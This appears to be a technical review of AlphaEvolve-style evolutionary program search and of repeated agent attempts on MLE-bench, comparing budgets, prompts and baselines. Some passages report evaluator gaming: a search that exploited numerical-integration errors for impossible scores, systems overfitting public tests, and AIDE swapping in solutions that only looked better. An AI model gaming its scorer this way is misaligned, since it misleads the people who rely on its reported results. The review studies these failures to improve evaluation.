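In most of the mathematical work, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a construction, rather than programs that build one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to try to improve the best construction found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that tries millions of constructions. The "thousands" of samples that Novikov and colleagues report exclude these constructions, which make up much of the search.

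| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 |
| Multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix | 66 multiplications | 63 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | at least 592 | at least 593 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (upper bound) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

The first result drew the most attention. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody had found a method that needed fewer, worked on complex numbers and could be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known count for 14 matrix sizes. It started from a standard optimisation program, and one of the improved programs that Novikov and colleagues show took 15 successive changes.

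Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably optimal, so its success rate was probably above 20% on the problems where improvement was possible. However, the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems and advised on how to pose them.

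The engineering results come from Google's own systems:

- **Data-centre scheduling.** AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for choosing which machine should run a job, starting from the rule already in use. Google deployed it across its data centres and measured a recovery of 0.7% of their total compute that would otherwise have gone unused.
- **Training kernels.** A new rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications made one kernel, a low-level program for Google's TPU chips, 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues say this took days, where engineers would have needed months.
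- **Attention on GPUs.** A kernel for FlashAttention, the standard way to compute a central step of Transformers, became 32% faster, and the code around it 15% faster.
- **Chip design.** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the saving, and later design software found the same improvement independently.

These results are useful because the programs run constantly at very large scale. The searches also had good evaluators. Google could simulate a scheduling rule on past workloads, and the team tested the kernel rule on input sizes that the search had not used. The percentages are Google's own measurements.

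### The ablations and the missing budgets

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see which mattered. On matrix multiplication, they tested it without evolution, without extra context in the prompts, without evolving the prompt instructions, with only the small language model, and with only one function open to change. On the sphere problem, they tested only the first two changes. They ran each setting with three random seeds. The full system beat every reduced version, and they call each difference significant.

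The version without evolution sampled independently, giving the model the same starting program every time, so the model had to make all the necessary changes in a single rewrite. This is a severe handicap if the starting program is simple and the solution is 15 changes away, but a much smaller one if the first prompt already contains the main ideas. Gideoni and colleagues included such hints in their prompts and found that plain sampling was often competitive.

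It's hard to learn anything about diminishing returns from these experiments, because the charts show compute only as a percentage of an unstated total. They show that a reduced version falls behind, but not whether it would catch up with two or twenty times the compute, or how much compute that would be.

Outside researchers can compare only final scores because nobody outside Google knows how much compute AlphaEvolve used to get its results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, but this is weak evidence about which system searches more efficiently.

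### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They report that it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, but their summary gives no exact counts. They aimed to report every problem they tried, including failures and brief attempts.

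They judge AlphaEvolve to be good at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find, but the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. It also can't prove that nothing better exists, because it only produces examples. Other systems have since gone further. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 5.6 Pro models resolved many of Erdős's problems, and that its Astra model produced ten results on longstanding questions, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

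On one of the 67 problems, a short run could easily have been mistaken for a plateau. The problem is to find how closely a certain kind of smoothed function can resemble a flat block, and higher scores are better. In a quick experiment, AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other mathematicians then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimisation. Georgiev and colleagues ran their experiment longer, and after a few hours AlphaEvolve also began to use gradients. Several hours later it had reached 0.961, an improvement on 0.8962 about nine times as large as the gain from the quick experiment.

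### More workers, or a cheaper model

Georgiev and colleagues measured the effect of width on another problem of this type, where evaluation is fast. They ran AlphaEvolve with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads that share their best constructions, and averaged 100, 40, 20 and 10 runs respectively, so every setting had 200 threads in total. The results were noisy, but runs with 20 threads consistently passed the best published result much sooner than runs with 2.

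The faster runs also used more model calls in total. Twenty threads make calls about ten times as fast as two, so the higher total means that the speedup was less than tenfold. Part of the extra work was presumably redundant, because each thread proposes changes without seeing the results of work still under way in the others. Georgiev and colleagues recommend many threads to save time and fewer threads over a longer period to save money.

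They also compared an expensive language model with a smaller one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The small model needed about twice as many calls to do equally well. If the calls were of similar length, its bill would be between a seventh and a fifteenth as large, and beating the published result this way cost a few dollars. But each call also requires an evaluation, so twice the calls means twice the evaluation compute. The small model saves money when an evaluation takes 100 seconds, but it could be a poor choice when an evaluation takes 100 compute-hours.

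On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions, however cheap its calls were. But runs that used only the strong model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally called a weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas, though worse on average, add variety. This is plausible because the best of many draws depends on their spread as well as their average.

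### What people supplied

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. The contents of the prompt often decided the result. The table shows three cases. In the first, q is the number of elements in a finite number system, and O(q log q) means at most a constant times q log q.

| Problem | Without help | What people added | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Nikodym set in a plane of q² points | Saved O(q log q) points | The fact that saving about q^1.5 points was possible | Saved about q^1.5 points |
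| Difference bases (lower is better) | No improvement on 2.6571 | Code for a known family, Singer difference sets | 2.6390 |
| Overlapping n thin triangles to cover the least area, for any n | Worse than a known construction when n is large | The known construction, as inspiration | Programs that extend it to more values of n |

In the first case, people told AlphaEvolve how small the set could be but not how to build it, and the search immediately found sets nearly that small. Such a target is available only when somebody has already solved the problem. In the second case, the improvement was new, but it started from a family of sets that mathematicians already knew. Georgiev and colleagues found that experts in a problem's subject always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did.

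The choice of score mattered as much as the hints. On a problem about cylinders that touch one another, a score that counted the touching cylinders would have given no credit for near misses. A score based on the distances between cylinders let the search improve gradually, and worked faster and better. The evolutionary search in AutoML-Zero also needed partial solutions to score better than complete failures.

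The evaluators also had to be hard to exploit. On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and it always ended up with a wildly irregular one that took advantage of errors in the numerical integration to get an impossibly high score. More processors would only have led it to such functions sooner. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried this problem again, they would allow only bounded functions made of steps of fixed size, a setup that had improved the bounds on related problems.

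Writing down a task for AlphaEvolve can take much longer than the few hours Georgiev and colleagues needed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months working out which goals, constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they wanted only after seeing early results. The difference probably reflects both the users' experience and the problems, since mathematical constructions usually come with a ready-made score. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers must supply starting code that already works and define their own metrics.

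### What the searches change

A final score doesn't show whether a search found a new algorithm or only better settings for an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program from 121 runs of four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs used five language models on six mathematical problems and ten programming contests, and each lasted 100 steps.

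A language model sorted the changes into nine types, and its labels agreed well with those people gave to a sample of 200. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings. The types most likely to raise the score were much rarer. Compared with other changes, the odds of raising the score were 3.6 times as high for adding an external software library, 1.6 times as high for making the code more efficient, and 1.55 times as high for restructuring the algorithm. The 3.6 figure is uncertain because only 104 of the more than 10,000 edits added a library.

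The searches also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were identical to lines that the same chain of programs had deleted, typically about five steps earlier. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. A returning line isn't always wasted, because a program may need it again after something else has changed. But a steady rise suggests that the models were running out of new things to try.

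Most runs were shallow. After 100 steps, the best program was typically only six changes away from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the programming contests. The typical run reached its best score about three quarters of the way through on the mathematical problems and about halfway through on the contests. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a sudden large gain followed by no further improvement.

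They also tested how much finding a new best program depends on luck. For 36 cases in which a run had found one, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but almost none was identical to the original, and the typical one reached 76% of the original's score. A breakthrough is therefore one of the better results among the many programs a prompt could have produced, and a search that samples each promising prompt only once will miss some breakthroughs.

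For the mathematical problems, Pelleriti and colleagues asked how much of the improvement came from tuning. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model identify the adjustable numbers in each, and tuned them with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to test. With 24 evaluations per program, 22 of the 36 improved. Of the 15 that they compared with the final result of the run, 13 matched or beat it. In one case, the full run reached 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of it reached 0.886. A numerical optimiser using few evaluations could have replaced much of the later search, leaving the language model to change the structure of programs.

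On the programming contests, higher public test scores didn't always mean better programs. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the runs on the contests' private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, two systems both improved their public scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

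These findings come from short runs of open-source systems and may not fully carry over to AlphaEvolve, which uses longer runs and richer prompts. But they offer a plausible reason why extra steps help less and less: after an early change of structure, a growing share of the work goes into tuning numbers and retrying old code.

### Encryption on TPUs

Structural changes can still bring large gains when the starting program has obvious room for improvement on the hardware. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve on programs that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. These programs run hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times slower than ordinary computation. Experts had already optimised the starting programs well, and the search ran on 100 TPU chips.

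Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve made one central operation 2.5 times faster, cutting it from 10 milliseconds to 4, and sped up two others by factors of 1.31 and 1.18. Three changes account for most of the 2.5-fold speedup. One processed several rounds of a loop together so that they could share data, and another split a large block of data so that the chip could load part of it while computing. The third, which saved the most time, removed an unnecessary conversion between number formats and by itself cut the main step from 6.3 milliseconds to about 3.5.

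The evaluator timed each program on a real chip and rejected any that gave wrong answers on encrypted test data or weakened the encryption. It also fed back a detailed record of where each program spent its time, which is far more informative than a single score. A person still reviews the best program before adding it to the library, because no automatic method can yet confirm that the new code always does the same thing as the old.

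## Testing an evolutionary system against plain sampling at the same budget

Nobody outside Google can compare AlphaEvolve with a simpler method on the same budget, but open-source systems make this kind of test possible. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes one that follows AlphaEvolve's loop but is designed to need far fewer programs. It favours parents that score well and have few offspring, rejects new programs that are nearly identical to old ones, and shifts its calls towards the language models whose changes have helped most. Every few steps, a model summarises what has worked and adds advice to the prompts.

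Gideoni and colleagues tested whether these additions help by comparing ShinkaEvolve with their two simple procedures, independent sampling and the batched version, called sequential conditioned sampling. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the programs for both. Conditioned sampling uses batches of 20 and shows the model three random programs from the previous batch with their scores. After ten batches, the search starts over. Conditioned sampling has three settings, while ShinkaEvolve has tens of them.

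### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

The nine problems come from AlphaEvolve's list. Each method got $20 of model calls per problem and the same prompts, which contained very little mathematical advice. All three used Gemini 2.5 models, though ShinkaEvolve could also call the smaller versions. The $20 paid for 500 to 800 ShinkaEvolve steps. ShinkaEvolve could not match the two baselines at its defaults, so Gideoni and colleagues adjusted a few settings. Robert Lange, who led the ShinkaEvolve project, helped with the runs.

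Arrows in the table show whether higher or lower scores are better. AlphaEvolve's published results are included only for reference, because its prompts contained more advice and its budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | Numbers to choose | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 3 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
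| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 22 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points ↓ | 32 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Packing 26 circles ↑ | 78 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | Any number | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | Any number | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | Any number | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
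| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | Any number | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions ↑ | Any number | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on two. Against conditioned sampling, it won on three, tied on two and lost on four. Conditioned sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling did somewhat worse. The baselines took 1 to 3 hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about 10, because the baselines can evaluate many programs at the same time.

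Some of the baselines' wins mean little. On the sphere problem, both baselines placed 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve placed 402, but mathematicians already knew how to place 592.

Gideoni and colleagues also estimated how the methods would have compared at smaller budgets. They generated 2,000 independent programs per problem and applied the unbiased pass@k estimator, counting a program as a success if it matched the best score ShinkaEvolve had reached at the same cost. For conditioned sampling, they resampled whole sequences of batches. Conditioned sampling generally did better than ShinkaEvolve across the range of budgets. Measuring the budget in programs instead of dollars only slightly lowered the baselines' chances of matching ShinkaEvolve.

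### Hints and formulations

The expert hints in ShinkaEvolve's default circle-packing prompt seemed to matter a good deal. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt and everything else unchanged. Taken alone, this is weak evidence. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were bound to succeed, all three hinted runs would succeed by chance one time in five.

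The same hints did not help the baselines. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and conditioned sampling fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make and other methods don't. With a different hint, a function that computes the best radii exactly, independent sampling did reach ShinkaEvolve's packing with 1,000 programs. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt therefore measures the prompts as well as the systems.

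The formulation of a problem mattered even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. It limits how close to zero both can stop taking negative values. In the formulation that AlphaEvolve used, a candidate function has the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) · e^(−πx²)

where each H is a Hermite polynomial, one of a standard family, evaluated at √(2π)·x. The search only chooses the weights α. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms instead of four, and rescaled the polynomials so that the higher ones no longer caused numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then all reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Search within the old formulation had moved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, so the new formulation moved it roughly twenty times as far. A person had to make that change, because the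 formulation sits in the evaluator, which none of the three methods can edit.

Shrinking the search space had the opposite effect. With circle radii capped at 0.1, all three methods reached the same sum of radii, 2.514. With the function in Erdős's overlap problem limited to ten steps, they all got 0.3824, worse than the 0.381 they reached without the limit.

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space limits how good a result can be and that any reasonable method will reach that limit. The table supports this conclusion for only some problems. Four problems require a fixed quantity of numbers, between 3 and 78, and on each of these at least one $20 method matched or beat AlphaEvolve. On the five problems with no limit on how many numbers a program may use, none did. More search, better hints or a better method could each explain that gap, and we can't tell which without AlphaEvolve's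 budget. More search certainly helped on the second autocorrelation inequality, where AlphaEvolve's longer run reached 0.961.

### Programming contests

ALE-Bench LITE consists of ten contest problems from the Japanese site AtCoder. Each requires a program that finds good, rather than perfect, answers to a hard optimisation problem. One is to draw a polygon in the sea that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. ShinkaEvolve and the two baselines each generated 50 programs per problem.

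Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems and had a higher average score. Conditioned sampling's average would have been higher still without a poor result on the mackerel problem. Gideoni and colleagues offer two explanations but did not test between them. ShinkaEvolve often edits part of a program, while the baselines write a whole new one, and partial edits may waste steps when there are only 50. It also works strictly in sequence on these problems and may settle on a mediocre approach too early. Lange and colleagues saw signs of this when they started ShinkaEvolve from another agent's best solutions. It improved them by about 2.3% on average, mostly with changes that stayed close to the original algorithm.

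### Kaggle tasks and the value of feedback

The last comparison used ten Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Each method had 24 hours per competition on one GPU and submitted the solution with the best validation score. The competing method was AIDE, an agent system designed for Kaggle. It selects earlier solutions by score and keeps a memory of past programs and their results.

Programs for these tasks almost always crashed on the first try because the task description leaves out details of the data. Gideoni and colleagues therefore added a step to both baselines in which the model reads the error message and repairs the program until it runs. The three methods then differed in how much they drew on earlier results.

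| | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads error messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sees earlier working programs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selects earlier programs by score | No | No | Yes |
| Competitions level with or ahead of AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | |
| Level with or ahead of the median human competitor | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Medal-level score | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

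Independent sampling did worse than its two wins suggest. It won one competition by beating AIDE by 0.0001, and in the other, predicting taxi fares, all three methods did worse than the median competitor. Independent sampling seems to have done worse because it didn't see earlier working programs. In a competition on converting written English to its spoken form, it scored 0.9332, well below the median of 0.990, while conditioned sampling scored 0.9913, enough for a silver medal.

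Selecting by score, however, brought no visible gain over conditioned sampling. A working Kaggle program is long and has to handle many details of the data, so a model that starts from one can improve it without having to work out those details again. Any working program gives this advantage, and the best one may not help much more. The mathematical programs were much easier to get running, which would explain why independent sampling fell less far behind on those problems.

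Ten competitions are too few to show which method is better. If conditioned sampling and AIDE were equally good, conditioned sampling would still win six or more of the ten about 38% of the time.

### Ablations that favour evolution

Designers of evolutionary systems have run similar comparisons and reached the opposite conclusion. Lange and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parent programs on the circle-packing problem. The slowest to improve always started from the initial program and gave the model no feedback, which they treat as random search. Always using the best program so far led to quick early gains and then a plateau, while ShinkaEvolve's weighted choice kept improving. Rejecting near-copies also helped considerably.

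*CodeEvolve* compares its full system with a version without evolution, which prompted the model repeatedly with the same starting program. Only the full system passed AlphaEvolve's score on packing 32 circles. A simpler form of evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to match it on 26 circles. The full system had the best single result on all nine problems, though its average over three runs was not the highest on two of them.

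These results conflict less with the $20 test than they seem to. On circle packing, independent sampling did worse than ShinkaEvolve in both tests. The versions without evolution were also weaker baselines than the independent sampler Gideoni and colleagues used in the $20 test. That sampler wrote complete programs with a strong model, while the versions without evolution, like AlphaEvolve without evolution, had to improve a simple starting program in a single step.

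A system's result also depends on who sets it up. *CodeEvolve* ran ShinkaEvolve on packing 26 circles with a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and ten separate populations instead of the two its designers had used for this problem. ShinkaEvolve's best result in three runs was 2.616, below the 2.63598 that Lange and Gideoni each got with it. The CodeEvolve system had the best result on six of the nine problems in the paper's comparison.

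CodeEvolve's results across models support the idea of a ceiling. On the 32-circle problem, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and Qwen3-Coder-30B each reached 2.93957 in their best of three runs, and the smaller gpt-oss-20B reached the same score with 50 more rounds. That five quite different models matched to five decimal places suggests they all found the same packing, and that a stronger model or a better search could add little. The models did differ in cost, at about $2 for the best run with Qwen and $17 with Gemini 2.5.

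### Single runs and small budgets

Because of the cost, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem. On circle packing that may be enough, since three runs of the CodeEvolve system differed by about 0.2%. On the second autocorrelation inequality, its three runs reached 94%, 88% and 89% of AlphaEvolve's score. ShinkaEvolve's lead over conditioned sampling on that problem was under 2%, which another run could easily reverse. (In a separate test on designing agents, noisy scores blurred the differences between methods altogether.)

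The budgets were standard for published work on these systems, and $20 is more than the $12 or so that Lange and colleagues spent on circle packing. But a company looking for a better algorithm would probably spend far more. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets, citing a study of mathematical proofs that used hundreds of dollars per problem.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The basic agent runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro in parallel, with nothing shared between them. Each copy edits a proof, reads the checker's error messages and tries again, then leaves notes for its own next session. The full agent adds an earlier theorem prover, AlphaProof, and an evolving database of unfinished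 proofs. An unfinished proof has no natural score, so a cheaper model ranks seven proofs at a time, and the system turns the rankings into chess-style ratings.

The full agent attempted 353 open problems from the collection of Paul Erdős and proved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the basic agent 100 attempts at each of the nine, and it proved all of them. The full agent cost about twice as much as the basic one on most of these problems, but between a fifth and a half as much on problems 125 and 138. Adding more copies of the basic agent raised its success rate, with diminishing returns.

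This matches the prediction of Gideoni and colleagues on the easier problems but contradicts it on two harder ones. Evolution's advantage also grew with task difficulty in AutoML-Zero. Sharing unfinished proofs plausibly helps when no single copy is likely to find every step alone.

The study's design limits how far it can settle the question. It used nine problems that the full agent had already solved, so any problem that only the basic agent could prove is missing. The reported costs cover only groups of copies that succeeded, which understates the cost of a method that often fails. Each copy of the basic agent also corrects its own work over many rounds, which makes it much deeper than the independent sampling in the $20 test. The study therefore really tests whether parallel workers should share results.

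The choice of model mattered more than any of this. The basic agent proved none of the nine problems when it ran on smaller Gemini models. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent for the 353 problems because, when they were planning the project, simple agents had done poorly on competition mathematics. They think the full agent's remaining advantage may shrink as models improve.

### Steps of a fair test

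The following procedure combines the recommendations of Gideoni and colleagues with the problems described above.

1. Choose the unit of budget that is actually scarce, such as dollars, evaluations or hours, and set the limit before the first run. Report the other units as well, because conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve were close in dollars and far apart in hours.
2. Give every method the same models, search space and starting information. The evaluator must also be the same, down to its numerical tolerance. ShinkaEvolve's main circle-packing run allowed overlaps of up to a millionth, and a run with exact checking needed more programs to reach nearly the same score.
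3. Run the test once with a plain prompt and once with expert hints, since hints written for one system may harm another.
4. Include both independent and conditioned sampling, and let them write whole programs. Where programs rarely run at the first try, add a repair step.
5. Spend similar effort on tuning each method, using problems that are not part of the test.
6. Repeat the runs. If three successes out of three against one out of three became nine out of nine against three out of nine, luck would explain the split about one time in 220 instead of one time in five. Nine runs of three methods on nine problems at $20 each would cost $4,860. Independent sampling can save some of that, because one large pool of programs can stand in for many smaller runs.
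7. Plot the chance of reaching a set score against the budget, and include failed runs in the cost.
8. If every method gets the same score, change the problem before drawing conclusions about the methods. A tie at the ceiling of a small search space says little about which of them would do better in a larger one.

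## Repeating an agent's attempt at a machine learning task

The Kaggle competitions used to compare plain sampling with AIDE come from MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024. The benchmark's designers also measured the effect of having an agent attempt the same competition again from the start.

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from 75 of 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They judged that an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution to 22 of them, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for the other 15, not counting the time to train models. For each competition, an agent receives the description and data and has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU to submit predictions for a test set. It can check that its file has the right format, but it doesn't see its score.

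The agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the competition's human leaderboard. Bronze goes to the top 10% in competitions with 1,000 or more teams and to the top 40% in those with fewer than 250. The benchmark score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. The human teams often had weeks or months, but agents can use methods invented after the older competitions took place.

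Agents sometimes stop before their 24 hours are up. AIDE keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until time runs out or the model has produced 500 solutions. Two general-purpose agents, MLAB and OpenHands, sometimes stopped within minutes. With GPT-4o, MLAB won medals in 0.8% of attempts, OpenHands in 4.4%, and AIDE in 8.7%.

### From one attempt to eight

Chan and colleagues ran AIDE on every competition 16 times with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and 36 times with GPT-4o. They used the unbiased pass@k estimator to calculate scores for up to half as many attempts as they had runs. O1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o's rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, about the same as o1-preview's score with one.

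Repeated attempts doubled the agents' scores, much less than if the attempts were independent and had equal odds on every competition. With a 16.9% chance of a medal on each competition, o1-preview would win medals on 1 − 0.831^8, or about 77%, of them in eight attempts. GPT-4o would reach about 42% in six attempts under the same assumption. The successes therefore cluster on the same competitions.

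The two published scores, at one and eight attempts, don't show how strong the clustering is. o1-preview might win a medal 49% of the time on about a third of the competitions and never on the rest, or it might always win on 14% of them and have a 3.3% chance on each of the others. Both mixes fit the scores. Leaving sampling error aside, any other mix that fits them gives results between these two at every number of attempts.

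| Attempts | Equal odds everywhere | 49% chance on a third, none on the rest | Certain on 14%, 3.3% chance on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 6 | 67% | 34% | 30% |
| 8 | 77% | 34% | 34% |
| 16 | 95% | 34% | 49% |
| 64 | 100% | 34% | 90% |

With the first mix, o1-preview would gain nothing from attempts beyond the eighth, while with the second, 64 attempts would win medals in almost every competition. Chan and colleagues describe the scores at six attempts as roughly double those at one. That is closer to the first mix, but the description is imprecise enough that o1-preview could still have small odds of a medal in many competitions.

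The extra medals also take far more compute than the first ones. One attempt at all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours and wins about 13 medals, at about 140 GPU-hours per medal. Seven more attempts take up to 12,600 GPU-hours and add medals in about 13 more competitions, at nearly 1,000 GPU-hours per medal.

Some of the gain from repeated attempts probably comes from avoiding breakdowns. Only 55% of GPT-4o's attempts and 83% of o1-preview's ended with a valid submission. Some agents, for example, overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which killed the run. A new attempt can avoid such a failure even if the agent has no better idea for the model.

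### More hours or a second GPU

Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o one 100-hour attempt at each competition, raised the limit to 5,000 solutions, and graded the agent's current best solution every hour. The score reached 11.8%. The agent won many of the medals in the first couple of hours and the rest slowly after that. The number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with one that only looked better.

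Four separate 24-hour attempts take about as much time as one 100-hour attempt. The same reasoning as for o1-preview, applied to GPT-4o's scores at one and six attempts, puts GPT-4o's score at four attempts between 13.8% and 16.2%. Restarting therefore looks better than continuing. However, the comparison favors restarting, because pass@4 assumes that somebody picks the right one of four submissions, while the long run depended on AIDE's own choices.

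Adding GPUs made no clear difference to how often GPT-4o won medals. It won them in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. More processors can help an agent only if it writes code that spreads the work across them.

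*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches a tree of possible solutions and favours those that run quickly. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it won medals in 56.0% of attempts. A larger version that ran two search trees at once reached 62.7%, but it also had two newer GPUs instead of one and four times as many processor cores, so the gain can't be attributed to the second tree alone.

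### When the medals arrive

In a cheaper test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MARS won medals in 28.4% of attempts with 4 hours, at a cost of $9.60, and in 43.1% with 24 hours, at a cost of $60.50. The 4-hour version therefore won medals about two thirds as often for about a sixth of the time and money.

The returns to a longer run fall off even faster for a stronger agent on easier tasks. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes a system that saves complete working states, including code and trained models, and can return to any of them when an approach fails. The team ran it three times on each of the 22 easiest competitions and recorded when each run first reached a medal. On average, 77.3% of runs had reached one after 12 hours and 80.3% after 24. Those averages correspond to 51 and 53 of the 66 runs, so 2 of the 15 runs without a medal after 12 hours reached one in the next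 12.

Whether a fresh start would have rescued more runs depends on why they failed. In the same test, the team removed the mechanism for going back to earlier states from one version of the system, and the part that stops unpromising training jobs from another. Neither reduced version won any more medals between hours 12 and 24. On a leaf-classification competition, both failed in all three runs, while the full system succeeded in all three. Restarting the reduced versions there would probably have produced more failures, because they lacked a capability.

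### Later scores

Agents have improved so much since 2024 that one attempt now scores higher than eight attempts by o1-preview. The scores below are averages over single attempts with a 24-hour limit, though the hardware differs.

| Agent | Model | Attempts that won a medal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 16.9% |
| AIDE | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 32.4% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% |
| FM Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% |
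| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.0% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 70.2% |

The first two rows use the same agent design. Replacing the model with one from late 2025 raised the score almost as much as seven extra attempts had, although the later test also used a faster GPU. The rest of the table shows that agent design matters too, since MARS scored 24 points more than AIDE with the same model on the same machine.

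None of these scores is a pass@3, because developers usually run each competition three times and report the average. But much of the repetition now happens within a single attempt. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) describes a Baidu system in which several agents first generate a varied set of solutions in parallel, and the system then evolves them in separate populations. ScienceFlow runs two workers that swap short summaries of their progress, and AIRA2 spreads one run over eight GPUs. A single attempt by one of these systems is a small parallel search, so its score is not strictly comparable with the score of one attempt by AIDE in 2024.

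ScienceFlow's 70.2% depends partly on its second GPU. From records of which competitions used both GPUs, the team estimates that the result would have been 63.6% with a limit of one. The estimate is based on existing runs, and an agent that knew about the limit might have planned around it.

The highest score found on the public leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-bench* in spring 2026 was higher still, at 77.8%. It came from Disarray, an agent that combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in an entry dated February. LoongFlow was second at 62.7%. Both entries have a tick in a column headed "Known Leakage", so neither score is reliable evidence of engineering skill. The ScienceFlow team calls its own result the state of the art, but its comparison does not include Disarray.

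### Possible memorisation

The competitions and many of the winning solutions are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Chan and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of one well-known Kaggle dataset when given the first few.

They made three checks on the benchmark results:

- They measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition, using the average probability it gave to the words of the competition page and the five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity showed no correlation with the agent's score.
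- They rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the tasks came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts, against 8.5% with the original text.
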